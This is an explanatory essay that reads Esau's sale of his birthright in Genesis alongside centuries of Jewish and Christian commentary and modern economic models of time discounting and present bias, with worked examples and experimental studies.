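# Esau's Sale of His Birthright as an Example of Impulsive Choice Over Time

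## The story in Genesis and how it became a byword for a bad trade

In Genesis, the first book of the Hebrew Bible, Esau comes home hungry and sells his rights as firstborn son to his twin brother Jacob for bread and lentil stew. Jews and Christians have retold the story for more than two thousand years, and English speakers who have never read it still talk of selling a birthright for "a mess of pottage". Modern retellings usually present Esau as an impulsive chooser who takes a small good now and loses a much larger one later. The text of Genesis offers some support for that reading, but less than the proverb suggests. The narrator covers the whole bargain in six verses and says very little about what Esau was thinking.

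### The bargain, step by step

Esau and Jacob are twin sons of Isaac and Rebekah and grandsons of Abraham, to whom God has promised land and descendants. Esau hunts, while Jacob stays among the tents. Isaac prefers Esau because he likes the game Esau brings home, and Rebekah prefers Jacob.

In the translation in StudyBible.info's *Genesis 25:27-34*, Esau comes in from the field "faint" while Jacob is cooking and asks for some of "that red pottage". In the blunter Hebrew, he asks only for "this red, red", and Rimon's *Birthright, Blessing and Choice* adds "stew" in brackets. The narrator explains that this is why people called Esau "Edom", meaning "red", which is also the name of the nation that Israelites traced to him.

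When Esau asks for food, Jacob replies, "Sell me this day thy birthright." Esau answers that he is "at the point to die" and asks what good a birthright would do him. Commentators have argued for centuries over whether he meant starvation, the dangers of hunting or something less literal. This is the only reason he gives, and it fits poorly with the image of him as a glutton. He argues that a birthright is useless to a dying man, not that the stew is worth more or that he can't wait.

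Jacob then asks Esau to swear an oath, again "this day", and Esau does. According to Biblical Archaeology Review (2009), a solemn oath in some biblical contracts bound the person who swore it irrevocably, even if the other party had obtained it by deceit. Medieval Jewish law held that nobody can transfer a thing that does not yet exist, and jurists asked whether this rule covered a future inheritance. The fourteenth-century scholar Jacob ben Asher, known as the Tur, reports in his commentary on Genesis that his father, the Rosh, argued from this story that an oath makes such a sale valid. The jurist Rivash disagreed because he did not think an episode from before the giving of the law at Sinai could settle a point of law.

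Jacob serves the food only after the oath, and the narrator does not mention bread and lentils until this point. Esau eats, drinks, gets up and leaves. The narrator then passes judgment on Esau but not on Jacob: "Thus Esau despised his birthright."

Esau never says before the meal that he values the birthright or means to keep it, so readers who think he abandoned his own plan are assuming he had one. He also shows no remorse after the meal, though later readers tend to assume it. If anything, the last verse suggests the opposite, because Esau has already eaten when the narrator says that he despised his birthright. Seforno, a sixteenth-century Italian commentator, concluded that hunger was probably not why Esau agreed, since he still belittled the birthright after eating. This is a difficulty for the impulsive reading, because a craving should weaken once it is satisfied, but it is not decisive.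 The Hebrew has a plain "and" where the English has "thus", and the narrator may be judging the sale as a whole rather than describing Esau's mood as he left.

### What the birthright was, and when it would have come

Genesis never defines the birthright. *Sale of the Birthright*, by the Jewish Bible-study project AlHaTorah, collects the main attempts to define it and notes that the Hebrew word occurs in only two other settings in the Bible. One is the law in Deuteronomy 21 that gives a firstborn son a double share of his father's property, and the other is a remark in 1 Chronicles 5 that Reuben's birthright passed to the sons of Joseph. Both suggest that the birthright concerned property. On the usual reckoning, a father of two sons divides his estate into three parts and the elder takes two, so the sale would have moved a third of Isaac's wealth from one twin to the other.

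Jacob never seems to receive the firstborn's double share of the inheritance. He leaves home with nothing and makes his fortune from his uncle Laban's flocks, and Genesis doesn't mention a double share when Isaac dies. Partly for this reason, commentators have interpreted the birthright in other ways. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, took it to be the firstborn's right to serve as priest and offer sacrifices, though the biblical evidence for firstborn priests before the Exodus is weak. Ramban (Nahmanides), in thirteenth-century Spain, suggested that the double share might not yet have existed and that Esau sold his standing as the next head of the family. For Abarbanel and several others, the birthright carried the promise to Abraham of the land and the role of founding the chosen people.

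Even those who agreed that the birthright meant property disagreed about the amount. Bekhor Shor, a twelfth-century French commentator, thought that the elder son took the entire estate. Ibn Ezra, his Spanish contemporary, thought that Isaac had become poor and there was little to take, but Ramban attacked each of his proofs. Depending on the interpretation, then, Esau sold something worth anywhere from almost nothing to the future of a nation. The charge that he gave up a large good for a small one depends on both what the birthright was worth and what he believed it was worth.

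Whatever they thought the birthright was, Rashi, Ibn Ezra and Ramban all agreed that it would matter only after Isaac's death, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Parashah of the Week Toldot* points out. Genesis 25 gives no date for the sale, but a tradition in the Talmud puts it on the day Abraham died, with Jacob cooking lentils as mourners' food for Isaac. By the ages that Genesis gives elsewhere, the twins were then fifteen, and Isaac died when they were 120. The wait would have been 105 years, although nobody in the story could have known that, and Isaac himself expected to die much sooner.

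Chizkuni, another medieval commentator, made the delay longer. He took the inheritance to be the land of Israel, which God had told Abraham his descendants would possess only after four hundred years. On that reading, Esau would not have lived to enjoy the birthright, so he was weighing a meal for himself against the prospects of descendants not yet born, which is a different problem from being unable to wait for a reward of his own.

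### Where the regret comes from

Esau's weeping, which some readers connect with the sale of his birthright, comes in a later chapter, when he loses his father's blessing. In Genesis 27 Isaac, old and blind, intends to give Esau his deathbed blessing. Rebekah dresses Jacob in Esau's clothes, covers his hands and neck with goatskin and sends him in first, and Isaac mistakes him for Esau and blesses him. When Esau finds out, he bursts into "wild and bitter sobbing", in the translation reprinted in *Revisiting Biblical Games in a Bayesian Framework* (Dodell, 2013). He complains that Jacob has supplanted him twice: "First he took away my birthright", and then the blessing.

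In chapter 27, Esau weeps over the lost blessing. He expresses a grievance about the birthright rather than remorse, saying that Jacob took it, although the narrator had said that Esau sold it. A few verses earlier he had introduced himself to his father as "your first-born", as if the sale had changed nothing. Rashbam, Rashi's grandson, did hear regret in the complaint. He read Esau as a fickle man who saw no value in the birthright during his meal and wanted it back later. That is a fair reading of the two chapters together, but chapter 25 alone does not support it.

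The Letter to the Hebrews, an early Christian text by an unknown author, combines the two episodes. Hebrews 12:16–17 warns readers not to be "profane" like Esau, who sold his birthright "for one morsel of meat", later wanted to inherit the blessing, and failed to get it though he begged with tears. This finally gives moralists the sequence they need, a sale followed by a change of heart that comes too late. But Esau weeps for the blessing, and the passage faults him for irreverence, not haste. Hitchhiker's Guide to Religion, a popular website, nonetheless treats the verse as the model for "every short-term-thinking trade", and many preachers would agree.

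### "A mess of pottage"

Medieval critics of the bargain often attacked Jacob. *Sale of the Birthright* quotes a friar who told a French rabbi that Jacob was a thief and the worst of usurers, since he had given one bowl of food for a birthright worth a thousand marks. Some Jewish commentators, including Rashbam, replied that Jacob had paid the full price in money and that the meal sealed the deal, as meals between merchants did. Genesis mentions no money, and Bekhor Shor flatly rejected this explanation.

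The English phrase "mess of pottage" led readers to blame Esau for the trade. A "mess" was a serving of food and "pottage" a thick soup, but the phrase isn't in the text of any English version of Genesis. Its earliest known use is from about 1452, when the friar John Capgrave, summarising one of his own sermons, wrote that Jacob bought "his fader blessing for a mese of potage". Capgrave, too, had confused the blessing with the birthright. In 1537 the editor of the Matthew Bible put the phrase in the summary at the head of Genesis 25, and the Great Bible of 1539 and the Geneva Bible of 1560 kept it. Generations of readers therefore saw it on the same page as the biblical text, which probably explains why so many people think it is a quotation from Scripture.

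By the seventeenth century "a mess of pottage" was a stock expression, and writers used it for bad bargains of every kind. In 1689 Benjamin Keach applied it to politicians who had sold English liberties. Thoreau refused to sell his mornings and afternoons to society for a mess of pottage. Byron treated Esau as a poor negotiator who "shouldst have gotten more, or eaten less". In an English translation of Marx's *Capital*, social conditions compel the worker to sell his birthright for a mess of pottage, which in Marx's German is simply a dish of lentils. None of these writers is much interested in waiting.

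### From bad bargain to impatience

Reading the sale as a failure of patience means treating it as an intertemporal choice, a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Most people give a good that comes later less weight than the same good now, which economists call discounting. Discounting is not a vice in itself. Someone who discounts heavily enough will prefer a bowl of stew today to an estate in several decades, and may never regret it. Taking the sooner thing also doesn't prove that a person discounts heavily, since he may doubt that the later thing will come. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues argue in *Measuring Time Preferences* that even in experiments that offer people money earlier or later, factors distinct from time preference drive part of what people choose.

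The idea that Esau was shortsighted is old. Ramban wrote that Esau, like all fools, lived in the moment and gave no thought to the future. Recent writers have added the language of self-control. A 1975 devotional, Christianity Today's *What Is My Mess of Pottage?*, gives Esau the motto "I want what I want at any price". Aish, a Jewish educational site, writes of "the seduction of instant gratification", and Patheos' *Pottage Now* (2022) makes the delay explicit by noting that Esau was hungry at that moment, while his father had years to live. The Jewish Chronicle compares him to the quarter of under-35s in a bank's survey who had saved £500 or less.

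Esau's choice is most often compared to the marshmallow test, the Stanford experiment that offered small children one treat now or two if they waited. Evers-Hood's *Struggle between our inner Esau and Jacob* compares "poor, impulsive Esau" to the test, and Kehillat Beth Israel's sermon *Toldot 2021* (2021) notes that many people draw the same parallel. Sinai and Synapses' *Did Esau Fail the Marshmallow Experiment?* also draws it but largely sides with Esau, on the grounds that a hunter can never count on his next meal.

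The Latter-day Saint seminary manual teaches that Esau chose immediate gratification over eternal blessings. *The Birthright We Think We Lost* (2026), from the blog Wheat & Tares, objects that this oversimplifies a story that continues to chapter 33, where Esau forgives and embraces his brother Jacob. It also objects that the lesson treats hunger as a vice but accepts Jacob's opportunism as part of God's plan.

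Preachers have used Esau as an example far more than scholars have. Economists, psychologists and philosophers seem to mention him rarely, and discussions of self-control more often use Ulysses at the mast. The psychologist David Arnow does discuss him, in the Wexner Foundation's *When Leaders Make Bad Decisions*. Arnow notes that a good hunter must be patient, and that Esau later grew rich and commanded four hundred men, so there was more to him than impulse. He blames the lapse on something like decision fatigue, the wearing down of willpower over a long day of choices, and does not mention discounting. An anonymous Bible Hub page, *Esau's impulsive, short-sighted choice?*, does mention "delay-discounting studies", which measure how fast a reward loses value as the wait for it grows, but it is a devotional work rather than a psychological one.

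Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have come closer. The political scientist Steven Brams has spent decades applying the theory to the Bible. *Negotiation Games*, by Brams, Quarles and colleagues, lists the bargaining over the birthright among the cases it could have covered, but analyses Cain, Rahab and Solomon instead. It refers readers to Brams's earlier book, *Biblical Games*, for some of the others. That book puts Jacob and Esau in a chapter on family conflict, alongside Cain and Abel and Joseph and his brothers. Leah Dodell's *A Bayesian Blessing* (2018) builds on Brams's work but models the stolen blessing, not the sale, and concludes that Isaac must have wanted Jacob to fool him.

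Contrary to the sermons, the general thesis of the earlier book, *Biblical Games* (Brams, 1980), is that the characters acted rationally, meaning that each chose the best outcome he could get given his own preferences and what he knew of everyone else's. Applied to the sale, this would make Esau a bargainer in a weak position, because his brother had the only food at hand and knew it.

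## How models of discounting describe the trade

To model discounting, economists start with each good's utility on the day it arrives, meaning how good it is for the person who gets it. Genesis gives no numbers, so suppose the stew is worth 10 to Esau at the meal and the birthright is worth 100 when he inherits it twenty years later. Suppose also that the birthright is certain to arrive, that all its value comes at once, and that Esau can have only one of the two. Whether he sells then depends only on how he discounts.

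### Discounting at a constant rate

The standard model is exponential discounting, in which a good loses the same proportion of its value for every year of waiting. If a good will be worth A after a delay of D years, its value now is

V = A × δ^D

where δ (delta) is the discount factor for one year. With δ = 0.9, each year of waiting takes off a tenth. At the meal the birthright is worth 100 × 0.9^20, or 12.2, so Esau keeps it and goes without the stew. With δ = 0.85 the birthright is worth only 3.9, and he sells.

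The break-even point is a δ of about 0.891, so a modest difference in patience can change the outcome. The length of the wait matters just as much. Over the 105 years that the Talmudic tradition implies, Esau would sell even with a δ of 0.97, because the birthright would be worth 4.1 to him.

The Esau with δ = 0.85 would have planned the sale at any earlier date, so he is not giving in to temptation when he sells. Ten years before the meal, the prospect of the stew is worth 2.0 to him and the prospect of the birthright 0.8. Both values are smaller than they will be at the meal, but by the same proportion, so he already prefers the stew. Cohen and colleagues show that when two goods arrive τ years apart, the later one's weight relative to the earlier one's is always δ^τ, whatever today's date. They add that, if a good's weight depends only on how far off it is, exponential discounting is the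 only kind with this property.

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential model in 1937, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind, and he disclaimed any connection between that sum and their welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public policy, according to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*.

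### An extra weight on the present

Many people expect to behave better next week than they are behaving now, and a constant rate cannot produce that pattern. The most common repair is quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting, which adds a second number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. Total utility as seen from today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is today's utility, u₁ next year's, and so on. Everything later than the present takes a single extra cut of β, however near or far it is. This extra cut is called present bias.

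An Esau with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.7 sells at the meal because the stew is immediate and keeps its full value of 10, while β reduces the birthright from 12.2 to 8.5. Ten years earlier, both goods lay in the future, so β reduced both, leaving the stew at 2.4 and the birthright at 3.0. Even the day before the meal, he would have preferred the birthright, by 8.5 to 7.0. He had always planned to keep it and changes his mind only when the food is in front of him.

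A preference reversal is a switch from the larger, later good to the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one comes near. When no relevant circumstances have changed, the reversal is called dynamic inconsistency, because what Esau wants at the meal conflicts with what he earlier wanted himself to do there.

The formula does not specify how long "the present" lasts. If it covers a whole day, Esau is already willing at breakfast to sell his birthright for supper. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list "How soon is 'now'?" among the field's unsettled questions. They also note that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own utility against that of its descendants. That use is closer to Chizkuni's reading of the birthright, as land that only Esau's descendants would possess, than to a hungry man's temptation. Later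 economists applied the formula to a single person's life.

### The hyperbola

Psychologists more often use hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The parameter k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 a year, a good loses half its value over the first year of delay but less than 5 percent between the twentieth year and the twenty-first. At the meal the birthright is worth 100/21, or 4.8, which is less than the stew, so Esau sells. Ten years earlier the birthright is worth 100/31, or 3.2, against 0.9 for the stew, and he plans to keep the birthright. The two values are equal about 1.2 years before the meal, and from then on he prefers the stew.

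This doesn't look much like an impulse, since Esau would have been ready to sell for over a year before the meal. Changing k doesn't help much. The switch comes 2.22 − 1/k years before the meal, so a higher k moves it earlier, to a limit of about 2.2 years. It falls within the last month only if k is between 0.45 and roughly 0.47. In this example, β-δ discounting better describes a man who weakens at the last moment.

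The hyperbola has better support than the exponential curve in data on how people and animals value rewards at different delays. Madden and Johnson, in *A Delay Discounting Primer*, illustrate this with the median answers of 39 people about hypothetical sums of money. The best-fitting exponential curve overestimated the money's value at short delays and tended to underestimate it at long ones, while the hyperbola fit better throughout. They also note that exponential discounting can produce preference reversals if people discount large rewards more slowly than small ones, as experiments have found they do. Attempts to find this difference in animals have failed, although pigeons and rats also reverse their preferences.

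### Why one sale is not enough

| How Esau discounts | Ten years before the meal | At the meal | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Stew 3.5, birthright 4.2 | Stew 10, birthright 12.2 | Plans to keep, keeps |
| Exponential, δ = 0.85 | Stew 2.0, birthright 0.8 | Stew 10, birthright 3.9 | Plans to sell, sells |
| β-δ, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 | Stew 2.4, birthright 3.0 | Stew 10, birthright 8.5 | Plans to keep, sells |
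| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Stew 0.9, birthright 3.2 | Stew 10, birthright 4.8 | Plans to keep, sells |

Three of these four men sell, and someone watching the meal could not tell those three apart. The sale alone therefore shows neither present bias nor dynamic inconsistency. To identify either, an observer would also need to know what Esau had earlier preferred about the same trade, but Genesis reports only what he said and did once the stew was cooking.

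The earlier preference would also have to be specific. Ericson and Laibson define dynamic consistency in terms of preferences that take account of circumstances, including a person's bodily state. To test Esau's consistency, we would have to ask him at breakfast what he would want to do if he came home faint with hunger and Jacob demanded the birthright for a meal. If he says he would want to refuse but later accepts, his preferences are inconsistent. Selling is consistent with an earlier answer that he would want to sell in that state, even if he is fond of his birthright and thinks he is unlikely ever to be so hungry.

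The test of consistency compares what Esau wanted before the meal with what he wanted at it. Later regret can't replace that comparison. Twenty years on, the birthright is worth 100 and the stew is long gone, so even the Esau who had always meant to sell would now rather have the birthright. Even if his tears in Genesis 27 had been for the birthright instead of the blessing, they would be consistent with any of the three sellers.

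### Evidence that preferences reverse

Experimenters can make the second observation that Genesis lacks. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) reports an experiment with six pigeons kept at 80 percent of their normal feeding weight. Pecking a green key gave a bird two seconds' access to food, while pecking a white key gave it four seconds' access that always began four seconds later than the green key's would have. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier food did not let it start the next trial sooner.

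When the small reward was almost immediate, all six pigeons preferred it. Ainslie and Herrnstein then lengthened both delays equally, by up to twelve seconds, and all six switched to the larger reward. When the small reward became almost immediate again, four birds went back to it, but two stayed with the larger one. Under any of the formulas, the same delays should produce the same choice, so those two birds had probably learned something or formed a habit over the experiment's eleven months. The reversal is a difference between choices made at different delays, not a case of a pigeon making a plan and then breaking it.

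People respond to delay in a similar way. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both grew shorter.

In the experiment closest to Esau's situation, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack to receive at a stated time a week later, either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The options were fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. A week later, the experimenters returned and, without prior warning, let them choose again. The share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 51 percent in advance to 83 percent on the day. About seven in ten of those who had picked fruit switched to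 an unhealthy snack, while only 5 of the 101 who had picked an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

Hunger at the time of choosing also affected what people chose for the following week. Among people due to receive their snack after lunch, 44 percent of those who chose while hungry asked for something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of those who chose after lunch. People also took some account of their future hunger. Among those who chose after lunch, the share asking for an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 56 percent if the snack was due in the late afternoon instead.

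Hunger doesn't explain the whole reversal, though. The share choosing unhealthy snacks still rose from 78 percent to about 92 percent among people who were hungry on both occasions, and from 26 percent to about 70 percent among people who had just eaten on both occasions. Immediacy seems to have had an effect too. But the stakes were tiny compared with an inheritance, and both snacks arrived at the same moment; only their health effects came later.

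In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) measured present bias through work instead of food. Because work is unpleasant, a present-biased person puts it off. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and played short games of Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks at various rates of exchange. In the second week, with the work now due, they divided them again. A random draw determined which of their decisions counted. The $100 bonus came at the end however they divided the tasks, so the students were choosing only when to work.

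Participants had assigned in advance an average of 26.59 tasks to the second week, but when the day came they chose 24.12, about 9 percent fewer. The researchers estimated β at 0.89, a milder bias than the 0.7 in the example. With β = 0.89 and δ = 0.9, Esau would value the birthright at 10.8 and keep it.

A newer experiment found a stronger bias. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, had people do transcription work online over three days, at wages that varied from choice to choice, and paid everyone on the third day. This separated the effect of immediate work from the effect of immediate pay. Participants took on 14 percent more tasks for future days than for the same day, and they foresaw only part of this gap. The estimates of β for effort ran from 0.70 to 0.79, which would put the value of the birthright between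 8.5 and 9.6, so Esau would sell. The final sample was only 80 people, after the researchers dropped those with the most erratic answers. The break-even β in the example is 0.82, and the estimates from two careful experiments fall on either side of it, so they don't show what a typical person would have done in Esau's place.

Both effort experiments used a random draw to decide which choices took effect, so no single choice was certain to count. Reddinger (2025) tested whether this uncertainty hides some of the present bias. Workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain. If that result holds up, the usual designs understate how strongly people are drawn to a reward like Jacob's stew, which was both immediate and certain.

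Strack and Taubinsky (2026) raise a more basic objection to experiments in which people revise a choice. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, they prove that a revised choice is much weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems if people may have learned something in between. Suppose a man would slightly prefer chocolate to an apple on four days out of five, but on the fifth it would make him ill. Choosing a week ahead, without knowing which sort of day it will be, he sensibly asks for an apple. When the day comes, he usually switches to chocolate because he now knows it won't make him ill, not because his preferences are inconsistent.

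It is unlikely that many office workers in Amsterdam were in this position, but the snack data alone cannot rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can detect inconsistency if they can put a price on people's preferences, and Cerrone and colleagues designed their wage offers with this in mind.

### The trouble with money

Most research on discounting has used money rather than food or work. Of the 222 papers that Cohen and colleagues surveyed, more than 60 percent relied on choices between sums of money at different dates, such as $20 today or $30 in a week. Someone who finds those two offers equally good appears to discount at about 40 percent a week. But the models concern when people enjoy things, which may not be when they receive the money.

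A person who can save and borrow freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest and then spend it whenever she likes. Her choice therefore reflects the interest rate and is little evidence of her patience. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting utility in 1928. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a twenty-year-old who spreads a $100 windfall over her lifetime would raise her spending by about a penny a day. They also cite an experiment in which people could have a cheque immediately or a larger one in two weeks. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited more than two weeks to cash it.

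People in these experiments may take the smaller, earlier sum for reasons other than impatience. They may doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or they may be short of cash this month even if they discount very little. In a panel of American households from the early 1970s, people demanded less extra money for waiting when their finances improved. Because each additional dollar usually adds less utility than the one before, a researcher who treats $30 as 1.5 times as good as $20 will overestimate how heavily people discount.

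When experimenters control for trust and inconvenience, present bias over money almost disappears. Augenblick and colleagues also gave their students choices about money and estimated β between 0.97 and 0.99. Cerrone and colleagues likewise found no clear present bias over pay. However, the assumption that people spend money as soon as they receive it best fitted the data in one influential study. Even so, a low β for effort and a β near 1 for money are what one would expect if people discount experiences and treat dated payments as financial transactions.

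The stew Esau received suits a test of discounting because he ate it immediately, but the birthright fits less well. If it was property, a man with access to credit would have borrowed the price of a meal against it and kept the rest, but the story mentions no lender and no source of food except Jacob. If Jacob paid the full price in money, as Rashbam thought, Esau exchanged one asset for another of equal value, and the sale is no evidence of how he discounted the future.

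## Other explanations of Esau's choice

Esau said he was selling his birthright because it was no use to a dying man. Readers who take this reason seriously have found several motives that would make sense even for a patient man.

### Starvation

According to *Sale of the Birthright*, Bekhor Shor took literally Esau's statement that he was about to die. In this reading, Esau was starving after a long hunting expedition, and the brothers were too far from home for him to find other food. Anyone would put his life before his money. Esau also trusted that his father loved him enough to leave him everything despite the sale. If Bekhor Shor is right, patience is irrelevant to the choice, because Esau had to eat to live long enough to inherit.

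Ancient retellings make Esau's hunger more severe. *Jubilees*, a Jewish work of the second century BCE, sets the sale during a famine, which Genesis doesn't mention until the next chapter. The first-century historian Josephus describes Esau as a child "pinched with famine".

Genesis only weakly supports the idea that Esau was starving. The Hebrew word for his condition is closer to "tired", which is Rimon's translation, than to "famished", which appears in a version on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Esau comes in "from the field", so he seems to be coming home, and Isaac's household presumably had other food. After the meal he is well enough to get up and leave.

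### Craving

The German rabbi David Zvi Hoffmann thought that Esau only felt as if he would die without the stew. Esau's wording suits a craving. His verb for "feed me" is one the rabbis used for pouring food into a camel's mouth, and Rashbam observed that people in a hurry repeat themselves, as Esau does with "red, red".

The economist George Loewenstein gave the standard modern account of such states in 1996. He called hunger, thirst, pain and drug craving "visceral" influences, and argued that as they intensify, they narrow a person's attention to the present and to whatever would bring relief. Irving Fisher's *The theory of interest* (1930) quotes a much earlier description by the Scottish economist John Rae. Rae wrote that a desired object that is present seems to rouse all the faculties and fix them on it, while future goods look "dull and dubious".

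A craving could lead Esau to sell his birthright without making him less patient. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the birthright is worth 12.2 at the time of the meal. If hunger raises the value of the stew from 10 to 13, he sells. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*. Depriving people of something may change how much they value it without changing their discounting.

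Hunger may also make people less patient. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested fifty people once after a ten-hour fast and once when they had recently eaten. Participants made hypothetical choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. When they had fasted, the delay at which a reward lost half its value fell from 35 days to 3 for chocolate, from 90 to 40 for money, and from 40 to 12 for song downloads. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.30 for food, which is very large, and a little over 0.6 for money and music.

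The result for money is more relevant to Esau, since the birthright wasn't food. But at these rates he would have sold it even if he weren't hungry. With the half-life of 90 days, a birthright twenty years away would be worth 1.2, and hunger would reduce that to 0.5. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, which came from answers about £20 and delays of up to a year. Still, it shows that hunger can greatly reduce patience without changing the decision.

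Other evidence is mixed. The review by Downey and colleagues included only one experiment on hungry people, Skrynka and Vincent's. In the same review, hungry pigeons were no less patient, and thirsty rats were, if anything, slightly more patient about water. Rhesus monkeys given less food became less patient, but their reward was the drug phencyclidine. De Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, found that hungry people appreciated large future rewards better than people who had eaten. Skrynka and Vincent find this hard to interpret because the study compared separate groups of people, and its hungry group was more patient even about food.

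Two studies come closer to Esau's situation. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes an experiment by Kirk and Logue in which people who ate soup first were more willing to wait for a larger amount of apple juice. Bellitti, L'Insalata and Fazzino (2025), in *Discounting of Hyper-Palatable Foods Is Associated with Eating Motives*, gave 296 adults several kinds of choice, including one between very tasty food now and money later. A stronger preference for the immediate food was associated with binge eating and eating for pleasure. Choices between two amounts of money, or two amounts of food, were not associated with either. This suggests that people who preferred the immediate food had a weakness for food rather than a general inability to wait.

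All of this is compatible with calling Esau impulsive, since most people use the word to mean giving up something important to satisfy a craving. The description would be wrong only if he was actually starving.

### A hunter's chances of outliving his father

Several leading medieval commentators thought that Esau was talking about the danger of his work rather than his hunger. Ibn Ezra, as translated in the Lookstein Center's *And Esav Despised the Birthright*, explains that Esau risked his life every time he hunted and might die before his father. Rashbam gives his own father's explanation, in which Esau says that he goes out daily among bears and lions and asks why he should wait for a firstborn's share.

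Ramban agreed, writing in his commentary, which Sefaria reproduces in English, that Esau was likely to die before Isaac. He found support in the last verse, where Esau gets up and goes. Ramban took this to mean that Esau went back to hunting, which had made the birthright worthless to him.

The timing of Esau's remark weakens this reading. He says he is about to die just after asking for food because he is faint, so he seems to be talking about his hunger. His argument makes sense either way, though, because the birthright is useless to him if he dies, whether from starvation or a lion attack.

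Economists have long treated mortality as a reason for impatience. In a passage that Fisher quotes, Rae imagined people who lived forever, kept their capacity for enjoyment and followed reason alone. He thought they would pay as much attention to a pleasure fifty years away as to one fifty minutes away. But real people know that they may die in a few days and must die in a few years, and Rae asked why they should provide goods that they may never enjoy.

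Ericson and Laibson state formally that a perfectly patient person should discount a future reward at the rate at which he risks losing it. Suppose Esau is perfectly patient, so he values a good in twenty years as highly as the same good now, provided he is alive to receive it. If his risk of death is 10 percent a year, his chance of surviving twenty years is 0.9^20, or 12.2 percent. The birthright is then worth 12.2, and he keeps it. If the risk is 15 percent a year, the birthright is worth 3.9, and he sells. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85 gave the same values earlier, so one could not tell from the sale alone whether Esau was impatient and safe or patient but in danger of dying.

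The break-even risk of death is about 10.9 percent a year, which is very high. A man facing it could expect to live only about nine more years. But the required risk falls as the wait grows, to about 2.2 percent a year over the 105 years of the Talmudic tradition. It also falls if Esau is a little impatient. With a twenty-year wait, neither a 5 percent annual risk of death nor a discount factor of 0.93 would make him sell on its own, but together they reduce the birthright's value to 8.4.

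Esau probably didn't know how dangerous hunting was. Suppose he thought it equally likely that hunting killed 5 percent or 20 percent of hunters a year, so he put his risk for the coming year at 12.5 percent. If he survived ten years, he would have good reason to think the lower rate was correct, and his estimate would fall to about 7 percent. He would therefore discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, as in hyperbolic discounting, but without any failure of self-control.

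Fisher thought that concern for one's heirs greatly weakens the effect of mortality, because a man who expects to die early may still want the inheritance for his children. Ramban places the sale before Esau's marriage, so Esau may have had nobody to keep it for.

Esau could still be called impulsive because he chose the danger he faced. Radak, a medieval commentator from Provence, criticised him for taking needless risks. Ramban explained the sale by Esau's poor chances of survival, but also called him a fool with no thought for tomorrow. These claims conflict, because a man who works out whether he will outlive his father is thinking about the future.

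### A birthright he did not want

Perhaps Esau simply didn't value the birthright. He asks what use it is to him, and the narrator says after the meal that he despised it. He needn't have thought it worthless, since with a discount factor of 0.9 he would sell any birthright he expected to be worth less than about 82 when it arrived.

Esau had reasons to value the birthright less than Jacob did. Rimon argues that the firstborn received a larger share because he had to manage and provide for the family. Abarbanel imagined Jacob offering Esau a choice: either run the household himself or let Jacob do the work and have the title. Esau preferred the open country. Rashi linked the birthright to priestly service, in which breaking the rules could incur the death penalty. On that view, "I am about to die" means that the birthright might kill him.

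In the *Zohar*, the central work of Jewish mysticism, Rabbi Shimon says that Esau had despised the birthright from the beginning and had asked Jacob to take it for nothing. When his companions ask why Jacob would not feed his brother without payment, he tells them that they deserve lashes for believing Esau over Jacob. The Lookstein Center finds some support for this account in the Hebrew grammar, which allows the reading "Jacob had given Esau bread", placing the meal before the sale. That reading is possible, but Jacob asks for the birthright in direct reply to a request for food, so the stew looks very much like the price.

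Esau's later complaint that Jacob took his birthright also counts against settled indifference, though he may have come to value it only when he was older. Contempt for the birthright may also be a form of shortsightedness. Ericson and Laibson describe a model in which people are perfectly patient about rewards they can see clearly, but give too little weight to future rewards because they see them only dimly. A young man with little idea of what heading a family would be like might honestly say that he didn't care about the birthright.

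### Jacob's terms

Josephus blamed Jacob, who "made advantage of his brother's hunger" and forced him to give up the birthright. Later Jewish scholars discussed the sale in terms of the Talmud's rules on coerced sales and unfair prices. Abarbanel saw that paying in money would not have helped much, since Jacob would still have been bargaining with a starving man. Bekhor Shor, who thought the elder son inherited everything, had Jacob admit that he was looking after himself and loved his brother no more than that.

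Jacob's advantage explains the low price better than it explains Esau's decision to sell. If Esau valued the birthright at 3.9 and the stew at 10, he gained from the trade, but he would have gained far more if a second cook had been bidding against Jacob. He might also have preferred to offer a day's hunting or a share of his next kill, if Jacob had been willing to accept it. We can therefore infer little from the low price about how much he valued the birthright, except that he wanted it less than he wanted to eat.

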